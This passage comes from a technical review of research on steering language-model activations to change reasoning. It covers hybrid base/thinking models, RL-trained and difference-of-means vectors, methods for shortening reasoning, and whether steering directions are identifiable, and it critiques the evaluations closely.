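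The result also depends on the base model's prompt. The 2026 version uses a bare question-and-answer prompt to avoid suggesting any reasoning. The 2025 version used a chain-of-thought prompt, and with it the same Qwen2.5-32B scored 92.6 percent on GSM8K. That would close about 83 percent of the gap in the example without any steering. The figure is approximate because the two versions may differ in other ways, but most of the hybrid's gain on these easy problems could come just from writing out the steps. The experiments with a single SAE feature showed that a small intervention is enough to make a model do this.

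MATH500 is a better test because its problems are harder. In the 2025 version, Qwen2.5-32B scored 63.4 percent with a chain-of-thought prompt, which already had it writing out its steps, and the thinking model QwQ-32B scored 86.4 percent. The hybrid scored 84.4 percent, so steering closed 91 percent of the gap between the two models.

The 2026 version covers nine pairs of models and finds a large difference between two kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own solutions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. In distillation, a model learns to imitate solutions from a stronger thinking model. The hybrids recovered roughly 76 percent of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11 percent for the four distilled models. On GSM8K and MATH500, the hybrids steered 5 to 12 percent of tokens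 in the first group and 12 to 23 percent in the second, so the distilled pairs gained less even though more of their tokens were steered.

Separate evidence suggests that reinforcement learning changes a model less than training on example solutions does. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared next-token probabilities before and after training. Two models trained by reinforcement learning had almost the same probabilities as their base models at most tokens, more than 83 percent for one and more than 98 percent for the other. Training on example solutions changed the probabilities at many more tokens. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that training on examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance.

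Still, the 11 percent doesn't show that the other 89 percent is new ability. Venhoff and colleagues cut off the training solutions at 2,048 tokens, and distilled models often write more than that, so the vectors may have missed much of the later reasoning. For the distilled 14-billion-parameter model, 99 percent of the steering on MATH500 used only two behaviours, restating the problem and commenting on its own thinking. A better set of vectors might recover more.

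### What does the thinking model contribute?

The strongest reason to doubt the evidence from the hybrid is that the thinking model, which is better at math than the base model, processes everything the hybrid writes. Suppose the correct next number is "14", but the base model gives "12" a probability of 0.50 and "14" a probability of 0.45. If the thinking model would write "14", steering switches on. Almost any push away from "12" would then correct the mistake, and the correction would come from the thinking model's arithmetic.

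Venhoff and colleagues reply in the 2025 version that 15 vectors hold too little information to supply answers to hundreds of different problems. That is true of the vectors, but the signal that selects them differs for every problem. With 15 behaviours and steering at 12 percent of tokens, the signal could carry up to about one bit per token, or 500 bits over a 500-token solution. Ten bits are enough to specify a whole number from 1 to 1,000. The signal probably carries much less than 500 bits, because the behaviour is often predictable from the text, but its capacity is not small enough to rule out leaked answers.

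The ablations are more informative. In the 2025 version, Venhoff and colleagues also trained a general vector on random parts of the thinking model's solutions to capture their overall style, and added it alongside the other vectors. They then tested the hybrid of Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B on MATH500 with parts of it removed or scrambled.

| Version | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4 | 0% |
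| General vector only | 76.8 | 58% |
| General vector, random vectors for the behaviours | 77.2 | 60% |
| General vector, trained vectors for randomly chosen behaviours | 77.8 | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4 | 91% |

The general vector accounts for almost two thirds of the improvement without any choice of behaviour. The other seven or eight points require both the trained vectors and the right choice among them. Random vectors added almost nothing, which counts against the idea that adding any vector at the right moment would be enough. But the random vectors all had length 1, so they may have been too weak if the trained ones were longer.

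The scrambled choice of behaviour is harder to interpret. It shows that the thinking model's signal matters, but not whether the signal means "now check your work" or "that number is wrong". In the 2025 version, the thinking model also helped select tokens. The hybrid tried each vector at several strengths and kept the resulting token to which the thinking model assigned the highest probability. None of the three ablations was designed to measure the effect of that selection.

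In the 2026 version, the small network sets the strength instead. The four distilled pairs averaged a recovery of 51 percent on GSM8K and 35 percent on MATH500 in the earlier version, compared with the later 11 percent. The prompt and vector training also changed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the selection step, but a drop would be expected if the thinking model's selection had contributed to the earlier recovery.

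*Sparse but Critical* shows how much a stronger model can contribute through a few tokens. The Qwen Pilot Team had Qwen2.5-32B write solutions to AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. They took the next token from a version trained by reinforcement learning wherever the two models' probabilities differed enough.

| Training recipe | Tokens changed per solution | Base model | With the changed tokens |
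|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |

In both cases this was enough to match the trained model. Putting 29 of the base model's tokens into each SimpleRL solution had the reverse effect, lowering accuracy to the base model's level. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same kind of replacement to compare rules for choosing which tokens to change.

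*Sparse but Critical* concludes that training guides the model towards solutions the base model could already reach. Where the models differed, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time with DAPO and 90 percent with SimpleRL. But a base model that can make each choice may still rarely make all of them. If a solution depended on 38 choices and the base model got each one right with probability 0.9, it would get them all right only 1.8 percent of the time. One could call the improvement either better timing or a new ability to reason reliably.

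A direct test of the hybrid would train a small classifier to choose the behaviour from the base model's activations alone, then remove the thinking model. If accuracy stayed near 84 percent, corrections from the thinking model during the solution could not be the explanation. If accuracy fell to 77 percent, the thinking model's knowledge of the problem would remain a possible explanation, although the classifier might also just be poor.

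The only independent reproduction among the published responses doesn't settle this. Nasvytis (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the 2025 experiment on the smallest pair of models, where Venhoff and colleagues had reported a three-point loss on GSM8K. The hybrid lost 14.6 points with the original answer-extraction program and 19.0 points with an improved one. Nasvytis could not afford to grade answers with a language model, as Venhoff and colleagues' code normally does, and this difference or a coding error may explain the larger losses. The result suggests that the method is fragile, but not that it fails on the large models where it worked best.

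### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Steering vectors can be trained without a thinking model, using the base model's own successes. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one vector to the residual stream after every layer and trained only these vectors, using reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct final answer. The vectors are the same for every problem and every token, so they can't carry hints about a particular solution. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K after training on its separate training problems.

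| Model | Before training | Trained vectors | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 |

The vectors recovered most of the gain in every model, but the starting scores exaggerate how much of that gain was reasoning. The reward counted an answer only if the model put it in a LaTeX box, which an untrained model often doesn't do. Venhoff and colleagues measured 37.8 percent for the same Llama base model with a chain-of-thought prompt, compared with 1.1 percent here. Much of the apparent gain in the base models probably comes from learning to give an answer in the required form.

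Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies existing skills, based on the assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. That assumption doesn't always hold. For example, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-2.5)$, where $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, never fires. If a constant vector adds 1 to its input, it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1.5)$ and fires exactly when both are 1. The model now detects a combination it never detected before, although it already had the weights that add $x$ and $y$.

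A smaller intervention gives stronger evidence that the model already had the ability, because there is less room to store anything new. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, and a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters reached 91 percent on GSM8K. The numbers control a change to the weights, not a steering vector. The rules of arithmetic can't fit into 26 bytes, so the model must have known them already. A good prompt might also have brought the model close to this score, since Qwen2.5-14B scored 90.8 percent on the same benchmark with Venhoff and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompt.

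In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) examined what such vectors do. Across six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from MATH500 to competitions, the vectors raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy from 14.3 to 42.9 percent. Training all the weights raised it to 43.8 percent, and a single vector at the best layer raised it to 40.1 percent.

A vector at the last layer reached 29.4 percent, mostly by making the model more likely to begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt gave the unsteered model about three quarters of this gain. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the corresponding word was "Step", and its effect was weaker. The first word explains much of the last-layer vector's effect, but far less of the effect of the best vectors. The vector one layer earlier worked mainly through the final MLP block. It also made words such as "calculations" more likely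 relative to "solution", which may keep the model from stopping too soon.

Part of the gain comes from choosing tokens less randomly. The untrained Qwen model scores 14.3 percent with random sampling and 24.8 percent with greedy decoding. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same switch raises the score from 11.7 to 21.5 percent, while training all the weights raises it to 26.4 percent. Greedy decoding alone therefore gives Llama two thirds of the improvement that training appears to add.

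The vectors also work in related models. Sinii and colleagues added vectors trained in one model to another model of the same family, then compared the gain with the gain from vectors trained in the second model.

| Vectors from | Added to | Share of the gain from its own vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 |
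| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | −0.34 |

Vectors from a base model usually helped its instruction-trained version, which suggests that they act on something the two models share. This fits the view that the reasoning ability came from the original training on text. But it doesn't show that the shared part is reasoning, because a vector that makes the model open with a certain word, box its answer or sample more cautiously might transfer just as well.

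### A direction that works only after training

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that complicates the claim that the base model already has the behaviours. The experiment examines backtracking in Llama 3.1 8B and a distilled thinking model made from it. A model backtracks when it abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait".

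They had the thinking model write solutions, then ran both models over the same text. In each model, they averaged the activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before the thinking model backtracked, usually the start of the preceding sentence, and subtracted the average over the full solutions. This gave each model a difference-of-means vector at layer 10, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. They added each vector to each model and counted how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm".

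Both vectors made the thinking model backtrack more, and the base model's vector worked about as well as the thinking model's own. Neither made the base model backtrack more. The vector doesn't directly raise the probability of "Wait", and it increased backtracking much more than random noise or vectors for other kinds of reasoning step did. Ward and colleagues infer that the direction stands for something more abstract that both models represent, and that training taught the thinking model to respond to it by backtracking.

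On this account, part of the mechanism is new, although the direction already existed. The evidence comes from one pair of models, and it consists of word counts, which don't show whether backtracking led to more correct answers. The direction is active in much of the text where the model doesn't backtrack, and sometimes inactive where it does, so it can't be the whole trigger.

The failure in the base model is also weaker evidence than the success in the thinking model. The vector used here was a difference of means, which captures what tends to be present before backtracking, and a vector trained to produce backtracking might have worked. Venhoff and colleagues train their vectors that way, which may be why they find that base models can carry out each behaviour. But on the same pair of models, the 2025 version of their paper reports that steering raised the Llama base model's MATH500 score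 only from 27.8 to 29.6 percent, while the distilled model scored 79.8 percent.

The experiments are compatible if some kinds of training change a model more than others. Reinforcement learning on these models seems mostly to change which of the available continuations the model produces, and a fixed vector can reproduce much of that change. Distillation exposes a model to another model's way of writing, and may build new connections from old representations to new behaviour. The results could also differ because the distilled models' long solutions are harder to capture with a few vectors.

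Models without thinking training sometimes show the relevant behaviours too. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared thinking models with instruction-trained ones in seven families. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21 to 55 percent of the thinking models' responses and 3 to 15 percent of the instruction-trained models' responses, while planning was about equally common in both groups on MATH500. This fits the idea that training makes existing behaviours more frequent, but a behaviour that becomes more frequent doesn't necessarily predict correct answers.

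### What would prove that an ability is new?

Accuracy on a single attempt can't distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that rarely uses it. Yue and colleagues (2025) therefore used pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The base model that got all 38 choices right 1.8 percent of the time would solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts about 90 percent of the time. According to The Decoder, Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each gave only a few answers, but the base models did better when each gave many, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Training made the models succeed more reliably but narrowed the range of their answers.

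A high pass@k can also come from guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses would include the right one about 12 percent of the time. Researchers therefore need to check the reasoning as well as the answer before concluding that the base model has an ability.

A remaining gap between the hybrid and the thinking model would not prove that training had added something, because the vectors might be badly trained. To show that it had, Venhoff and colleagues would need problems that the thinking model solves regularly, that the base model never solves by sound reasoning in thousands of attempts, and that remain unsolved with better prompts and vectors at several layers. Sinii and colleagues would need similar problems that a model can solve after training all its weights but not after training only the vectors. The remaining differences on GSM8K don't show this,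 since training small additions to the weights closed most of them.

Ward and colleagues could test the new part of the mechanism more directly. They would first have to show that even a vector trained to make the base model backtrack fails to do so. They could then look for the weight changes that connect the existing direction to backtracking and copy only those into the base model. If the same vector then made the base model abandon wrong approaches and solve more problems, training would have added a connection that the base model lacked.

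## Can steering make reasoning more accurate or shorter?

Steering might help thinking models by changing how they reason, for example by making them check their work more often or by removing checks that never change the answer. It can't help just by getting them to reason, because they already write long reasoning before they answer.

### Turning reasoning habits up and down

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, steered three small thinking models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. They used 500 tasks, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking, and had GPT-4o label the behaviours in the models' reasoning. Thinking models used a larger share of their sentences than ordinary models did to backtrack, express uncertainty and test examples, and a smaller share to recall outside knowledge.

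For each of these four behaviours, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the labelled passages, including the token just before each one, and subtracted the average over all the reasoning. They used gradients to estimate the layer where adding the resulting vector would most change the next token. They skipped early layers, where the vectors mostly reflected particular words. In the Llama model, they chose layer 12 for all four behaviours.

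Venhoff and colleagues found that, on 50 new tasks, adding the vector for a behaviour made that behaviour more frequent and subtracting the vector made it rarer. They measured how much of the text showed the behaviour, but not whether the answers were correct.

### What would show that reasoning has improved?

Because answers cut off by a token limit earn no credit, steering can raise accuracy just by making answers shorter. A fair comparison therefore uses the same limit for steered and unsteered models, set high enough for nearly all answers to finish.

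Small tests also need several runs with different random seeds. If a model solves each of 30 competition problems half the time, its score varies by about nine percentage points from run to run. The test problems should come from a different source than the ones used to make the vector and choose its settings, preferably one the model can't have seen in training.

Steering also has to beat simpler methods, such as writing a good prompt or sampling several answers and taking the most common one. If a model is right 60 percent of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, the majority of three answers is right 65 percent of the time. Sampling does better if the wrong answers differ. A fair comparison gives steering and sampling the same total number of tokens.

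### Vectors from more reliable examples

Several recent methods build on SEAL, which Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025. SEAL splits a model's reasoning into paragraphs and uses keywords such as "wait" and "alternatively" to find those where the model reflects or changes its approach. It subtracts the average activation of the other paragraphs from the average for these, then steers the model away from the resulting direction at paragraph breaks.

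Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that most of the paragraphs SEAL selects are poor examples of a model reflecting or changing its approach. They took 541 paragraphs that SEAL had selected from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's output and had the model continue ten times from the text before each one. For 54 percent of the paragraphs, the model didn't reflect or change its approach in any of the ten runs. For only 36 paragraphs did it repeat the original behaviour in at least eight runs.

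They model the activation at such a paragraph as

$$h = z\,\delta + \mu + \epsilon$$

where $\delta$ is the direction of the behaviour, $z$ is 1 if the model is committed to the behaviour and 0 if it isn't, $\mu$ is the content of the problem, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The behaviour recurred in 16.7 percent of all continuations, so an average over the 541 paragraphs contains only about $0.167\,\delta$. An average over the 36 reliable ones contains about $0.9\,\delta$, a signal 5.4 times as strong. But a smaller sample also averages out less noise. If the noise is independent, it is about 3.9 times as large, so the signal improves relative to the noise by a factor of only about 1.4.

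Zhuang and colleagues also removed directions that vary with the question's subject. They tested the vector on MATH500 in the original model and two related ones, with these accuracies in percent.

| Model | Unsteered | Prompt to reflect less | SEAL | Reliable examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.8 | 67.2 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 66.2 | – | 76.6 | 81.6 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 72.6 | – | 75.2 | 81.2 |

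Vectors made from equally small random samples of paragraphs did no better than SEAL, so choosing reliable examples seems to help. It is less clear that the model reasons better. The 17.6-point gain was measured with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and steering shortened the original model's answers by about a third. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the unsteered model solved only 18.2 percent of the problems and the steered one 50.4 percent. Many unsteered answers were probably cut off, and without a test at a limit above 4,096 tokens, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from better reasoning. Zhuang and colleagues also chose the reliability threshold using the MATH500 questions themselves.

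*How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a steering vector from examples chosen by how the model attends to its own reasoning. As the model writes a correct final answer, its attention usually moves forward through the reasoning and keeps returning to a few key steps. Human annotators saw this pattern in 48 of 50 correct solutions and 4 of 50 incorrect ones. The vector is the difference between the model's activations on correct solutions where the pattern is clear and on incorrect ones where it is weak or absent.

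Steering with the selected examples raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.6 points across three thinking models and three sets of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a distilled Llama 8B model scored 85.8 percent without steering, 86.7 with an ordinary CAA vector, 87.1 with SEAL and 88.1 with the selected examples. The largest gain on AIME was from 25 to 29 problems solved out of 60, compared with 27 for the ordinary vector.

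### Steering only when the model is likely to fail

Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, compared right and wrong solutions to the same problems. From the MLP neurons whose average activation was positive in one group and negative in the other, they selected the 50 with the largest difference, about 0.03 percent of all neurons. At every generated token, their method, AdaRAS, pushes these neurons towards the values they have in correct solutions.

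This corrected some answers but made others wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict from the prompt's activations whether the model would fail, and steered only when it predicted failure. Given one AIME problem that the model fails and one that it solves, the classifier ranks the failed one as riskier about 83 percent of the time (an AUROC of about 0.83), compared with 50 percent for guessing. The table shows how many problems Qwen3-1.7B solved with greedy decoding.

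| Test | Unsteered | Always steered | Steered when failure is predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (23 problems) | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| AIME 2025 (22) | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Other AIME problems (150) | 71 | – | 79 |
| MATH500 (500) | 424 | – | 432 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 1,165 | – | 1,175 |

The reported gains of more than 13 points on the two recent AIME tests amount to three problems each. Steering did better than taking the most common of four sampled answers, which solved 11 problems on each test, and it used a quarter as many answers. It also did better than a prompt with three worked examples, which solved nine problems on one test and seven on the other.

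Greedy decoding seems to exaggerate the benefit of steering. With greedy decoding, AdaRAS raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model's score from 56.5 to 65.2 percent on AIME 2024 and from 63.6 to 77.3 percent on AIME 2025. With Qwen's recommended sampling settings and four seeds, the scores rose only from 60.9 to 62.0 percent and from 75.0 to 76.1 percent. The unsteered model did much better with sampling, so steering may mostly have compensated for the weakness of greedy decoding. Gains from steering were similarly uneven in RealControlBench's mathematics tests.

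### Judging an argument by its form

Steering beat chain-of-thought prompting by a wide margin on syllogisms, where the model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from two premises. For example, if everything with fins lives in the desert and dolphins have fins, it follows that dolphins live in the desert. Models often reject such arguments because the conclusion is false, and accept invalid arguments with true conclusions. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this bias by moving the activations towards those the model has when letters replace words like "dolphins".

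They paired 2,780 syllogisms with abstract versions, replacing "All flowers need water", for example, with "All X need Y". At several middle layers, they trained a small network to turn the activation from an ordinary syllogism into one from an abstract syllogism. Training moves the prediction towards an abstract example of the same validity and away from one of the opposite validity. During the test, the model reads each syllogism once so that the networks can compute a target $\hat a$ for each layer, then reads it again with the activation at token $t$ changed to

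$$h_t' = (1-\alpha_t)\,h_t + \alpha_t\,\hat a$$

The strength $\alpha_t$ rises from zero at the start of the syllogism to its maximum at the end.

The main score is accuracy multiplied by $1-\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the accuracy gap between syllogisms whose validity matches common sense and syllogisms whose validity conflicts with it. If a model gets 95 percent of the first kind right and 65 percent of the second, its accuracy is 80 percent and its score is $80\times 0.7=56$. On average, the models scored 58.1 without steering, 72.0 with chain-of-thought prompting, 95.9 with fine-tuning and 97.0 with steering. Maraia and colleagues ran the prompting and fine-tuning baselines on only one of their three data splits.

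Fine-tuning is the fairer comparison because it also uses syllogisms labelled valid or invalid. The data contain only 24 logical forms, so the training and test sets almost certainly share forms. The steered models scored 4 to 17 percent higher on ordinary English syllogisms than the unsteered models did on the abstract versions. If the networks only removed distracting content, the unsteered models' abstract score should be roughly the upper limit. The networks probably also add information about validity that they learned from the labels.

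Without further training, the networks also raised the average score in six other widely used languages from 47.8 to 85.6, so they learned more than English vocabulary. But steering lowered accuracy on a multilingual exam covering many subjects, more on factual questions than on reasoning questions, so the improvement seems specific to syllogisms.

### A vector that replaces a hint

Reinforcement learning can't learn from a problem if every attempt fails. GRPO, a common method, samples a group of answers and gives answer $i$ the advantage

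$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)+\varepsilon}$$

where the reward $R_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely. If all the answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Some methods add part of a worked solution to the question as a hint, but no hint is available when the model later faces a new problem.

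Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, train a steering vector to replace the hint. At each training step, the model answers the question with and without the hint. They adjust the vector so that the model, given only the question, favours the answers written with the hint over those written without it. They then update the model's weights with the vector switched off. After training, they keep the vector on for new problems.

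The table gives average pass@8 (the percentage of problems for which at least one of eight answers is correct) on four sets of competition mathematics.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Best earlier hint method | New method, vector off | New method, vector on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.6 | 35.7 | 37.5 | 35.7 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 50.5 | 53.6 | 51.3 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.7 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 18.9 | 22.6 |
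| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.0 | 29.3 | 33.0 | 30.5 | 35.2 |

Switching the vector off lowers the score by about four points. The weights were never trained with the vector on, so the drop can't come from removing something they had adapted to. Although Le and colleagues trained the vector only on mathematics, it also raised pass@8 by 3.7 to 9.1 points on logic questions and by 1.5 to 3.0 points on programming problems.

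But pass@8 can rise even if single answers are no more accurate. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each half the time. Both average 50 percent on a single attempt, but the first model's pass@8 is 50 percent and the second's is 99.6 percent. A vector that mainly makes answers more varied could therefore produce some of these gains. Comparing the accuracy of majority votes that use the same number of tokens would show how much a user benefits.

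### Is there a direction for being right?

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, looked for a direction that represents correctness itself. They created ChainSearch, a task based on the television game Countdown, in which a player combines six numbers to reach a target. In one example, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. The search first tries 6 × 75 = 450, backtracks, and then reaches the target with 10 × 50 − 75 = 425.

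After each step of the game, one can calculate whether the target is still reachable. Nwadike and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter transformer from scratch on written searches, including dead ends and backtracking, and then trained linear probes on its activations. The probes predicted better than chance from early in a search whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC reached about 0.94 by the end.

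The researchers made steering vectors from probe weights, from differences of means, and by gradient descent towards correct final answers. They varied the component, position, strength and frequency of steering, but nothing improved the answers consistently. In tests on 256 problems, the best settings corrected five wrong answers but made three or four right ones wrong. Steering with probe weights at all 22 attention heads corrected three answers and made seven wrong. Steering at more positions changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

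A probe can detect that a search has gone wrong, but correcting the mistake requires choosing a better move. The right move depends on the numbers in each problem, so a constant vector can't specify it. The hybrid model from the previous section avoids part of this difficulty because a thinking model repeatedly selects which vector to use.

The experiment is stronger evidence against large gains than against small ones. Steering corrected five answers and broke three, a net gain of 0.8 points with a 95 percent margin of error of about two points. This is compatible with the gains of one or two points that Chen and colleagues report. A tiny model trained on one kind of search may also lack general behaviors, such as rechecking a calculation, that steering could strengthen in a larger model.

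### Making reasoning shorter

Many of a thinking model's checks don't affect its answer. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) reports on 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, in which some paragraphs began with an expression of doubt. The model already had the right answer before 43 percent of these paragraphs, and in 97 percent of those cases the check left the answer unchanged. Vitenko tried to remove such checks by editing written explanations of the model's activations.

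The method uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models that translate between activations and text. One writes an explanation $e$ of an activation, and the other, $R$, turns the explanation back into an activation. Vitenko took 35 points in a single solution where the model was about to express doubt. The last paragraph of each explanation predicts what comes next, and Vitenko replaced it with a prediction that the solution would continue. If $T(e_i)$ is the edited explanation at point $i$, the edit changes the activation by

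$$\delta_i = R(T(e_i)) - R(e_i)$$

Scaling these differences to length 1 and averaging them gives one direction, $N$, which is scaled to length 1 again. From the 256th token of the reasoning onwards, VERS steers at each paragraph break:

$$h' = h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert N$$

At $\alpha=1$, the added vector is as long as the activation itself.

The meaning of an edit affects what the model writes. When Vitenko applied a single edit at low strength just before a paragraph starting with "Wait", the share of continuations that began with doubt fell from 96.5 to 74.2 percent. A random vector lowered it only to 94.1 percent. The opposite edit, applied before ordinary paragraphs, raised the share from 8.8 to 35.1 percent. Vitenko did not test whether the same replacement text would work without the explanations. This may matter because the autoencoder captures only about 30 percent of the variation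 in reasoning activations.

Vitenko also compared VERS with other ways of shortening reasoning, using Qwen3-1.7B, 400 MATH questions, four samples per question and the same token limit for every method.

| Method | Tokens saved (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| VERS, full strength | 32.2 | −3.1 |
| VERS, half strength | 29.8 | −1.6 |
| SEAL, tuned | 18.6 | −1.8 |
| Banning words of doubt where VERS would steer | 24.8 | −2.6 |
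| Banning words of doubt everywhere | 30.5 | −5.1 |
| DEER, which stops when a trial answer is confident enough | 37.6 | −2.9 |

Every method reduced accuracy, including SEAL, which had raised it by 12.6 points in the test by Zhuang and colleagues. The two tests used different models, and they must also have used different token limits, since Qwen3-1.7B's unsteered answers averaged 5,602 tokens on MATH500. Shortening a model's answers helps less when the unsteered answers already fit within the limit.

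Vitenko comes closest to a fair test of the steering methods here, with repeated samples, separate questions for choosing settings, and a prompt as a baseline. On the full GSM8K test, the prompt "Solve concisely. Avoid repeating calculations or explanations." saved 34.9 percent of tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, while VERS saved 45.8 percent and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On the 322 harder questions, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.6 points and VERS left it about the same. The prompt is worth trying first, although VERS saves more tokens.

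### Which checks are necessary?

Harder problems seem to need more of the checks that VERS removes. On MATH500, accuracy was unchanged at the easiest of five levels and fell by 8.2 points at the hardest. On 128 competition problems, VERS saved only 14 percent of tokens and lowered accuracy by 7.0 points. Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 235 billion parameters, lost between 3.2 and 5.6 points on the same problems. The missing checks may not explain all of the lost accuracy, because strong steering also made the 1.7B model switch into Chinese in 37 percent of its competition solutions.

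Vitenko also tested whether reasoning is still useful once the answer seems settled. The model reasoned until it had given the same trial answer four times in a row. Returning that answer gave accuracy 13.7 points lower than letting the model continue, so later reasoning often corrected it. Continuing with VERS cut the remaining reasoning by 75 percent and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, with an uncertainty of about three points either way.

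Ideally, steering would remove only the unnecessary checks. At a paragraph break, a probe could predict with an AUROC of 0.84 whether the model was about to start a check that would correct a wrong answer. But Vitenko tried two ways of steering more selectively, and neither improved the balance between accuracy and length. As in ChainSearch, the activations contained useful information about the reasoning, but steering did not produce better answers.

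## Is there one steering direction for a concept, or many?

If many different vectors are equally good at making a model's text more polite, we can't tell from their effect which of them the model itself uses to represent politeness, or whether it uses any of them.

### Directions with no effect on the output

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that for any steering vector there are infinitely many others that point in different directions and have the same effect. Let $o(h)$ be the logits that the model computes from the activation $h$. For small strengths, steering changes them by

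$$o(h+\alpha v) - o(h) \approx \alpha J v, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial o_i}{\partial h_j}$$

The Jacobian $J$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each coordinate of the activation. Each entry is the rate at which one logit changes as one coordinate increases. If $Jn = 0$ for some vector $n$, then $J(v+n) = Jv$, so adding $n$ to the steering vector $v$ does not change the output. The set of all such $n$ is the null space of $J$.

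In the three-dimensional example used earlier, the first coordinate was the logit of token A and the third was the logit of token B, so

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second coordinate has no effect on either logit, so the vector $(2,5,0)$ steers exactly as $(2,0,0)$ does. Both raise $P(A)$ to 0.82 at $\alpha=1.5$, although their cosine similarity is only 0.37. Even $(2,50,0)$ and $(2,-50,0)$, which point in almost opposite directions, have the same effect.

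The proof assumes that the later layers are differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out the trait, and that $J$ is not zero. These assumptions do not guarantee that the null space contains any nonzero vector. The example has fewer tokens than coordinates, which forces $J$ to map some direction to zero. A real model might have 50,000 tokens and 4,000 coordinates, so every direction could have some effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect a large null space because a model's outputs vary in far fewer ways than its vocabulary would allow. That is plausible, but it suggests that many directions have very small effects rather than none.

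Another argument is that one could change the coordinates of the activations, adjust the later weights to match, and get a different vector with the same effect. This shows that a vector's numbers depend on the coordinate system, but it doesn't give a second vector with the same effect in a model whose weights stay fixed.

The approximation holds only for small strengths. In the earlier example of leakage, steering with $(2,0,0)$ switched on an unrelated feature at a strength of about 1.5. Steering with $(2,5,0)$ switches it on at about 0.15, because the feature depends mostly on the second coordinate. If later layers use that feature, the two vectors no longer have the same effect at strengths between about 0.15 and 1.5. Steering that visibly changes a text may well be too strong for the approximation. A direction with no effect on the next token could still affect later tokens, through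 the keys and values used to compute them.

### Did the vectors steer at all?

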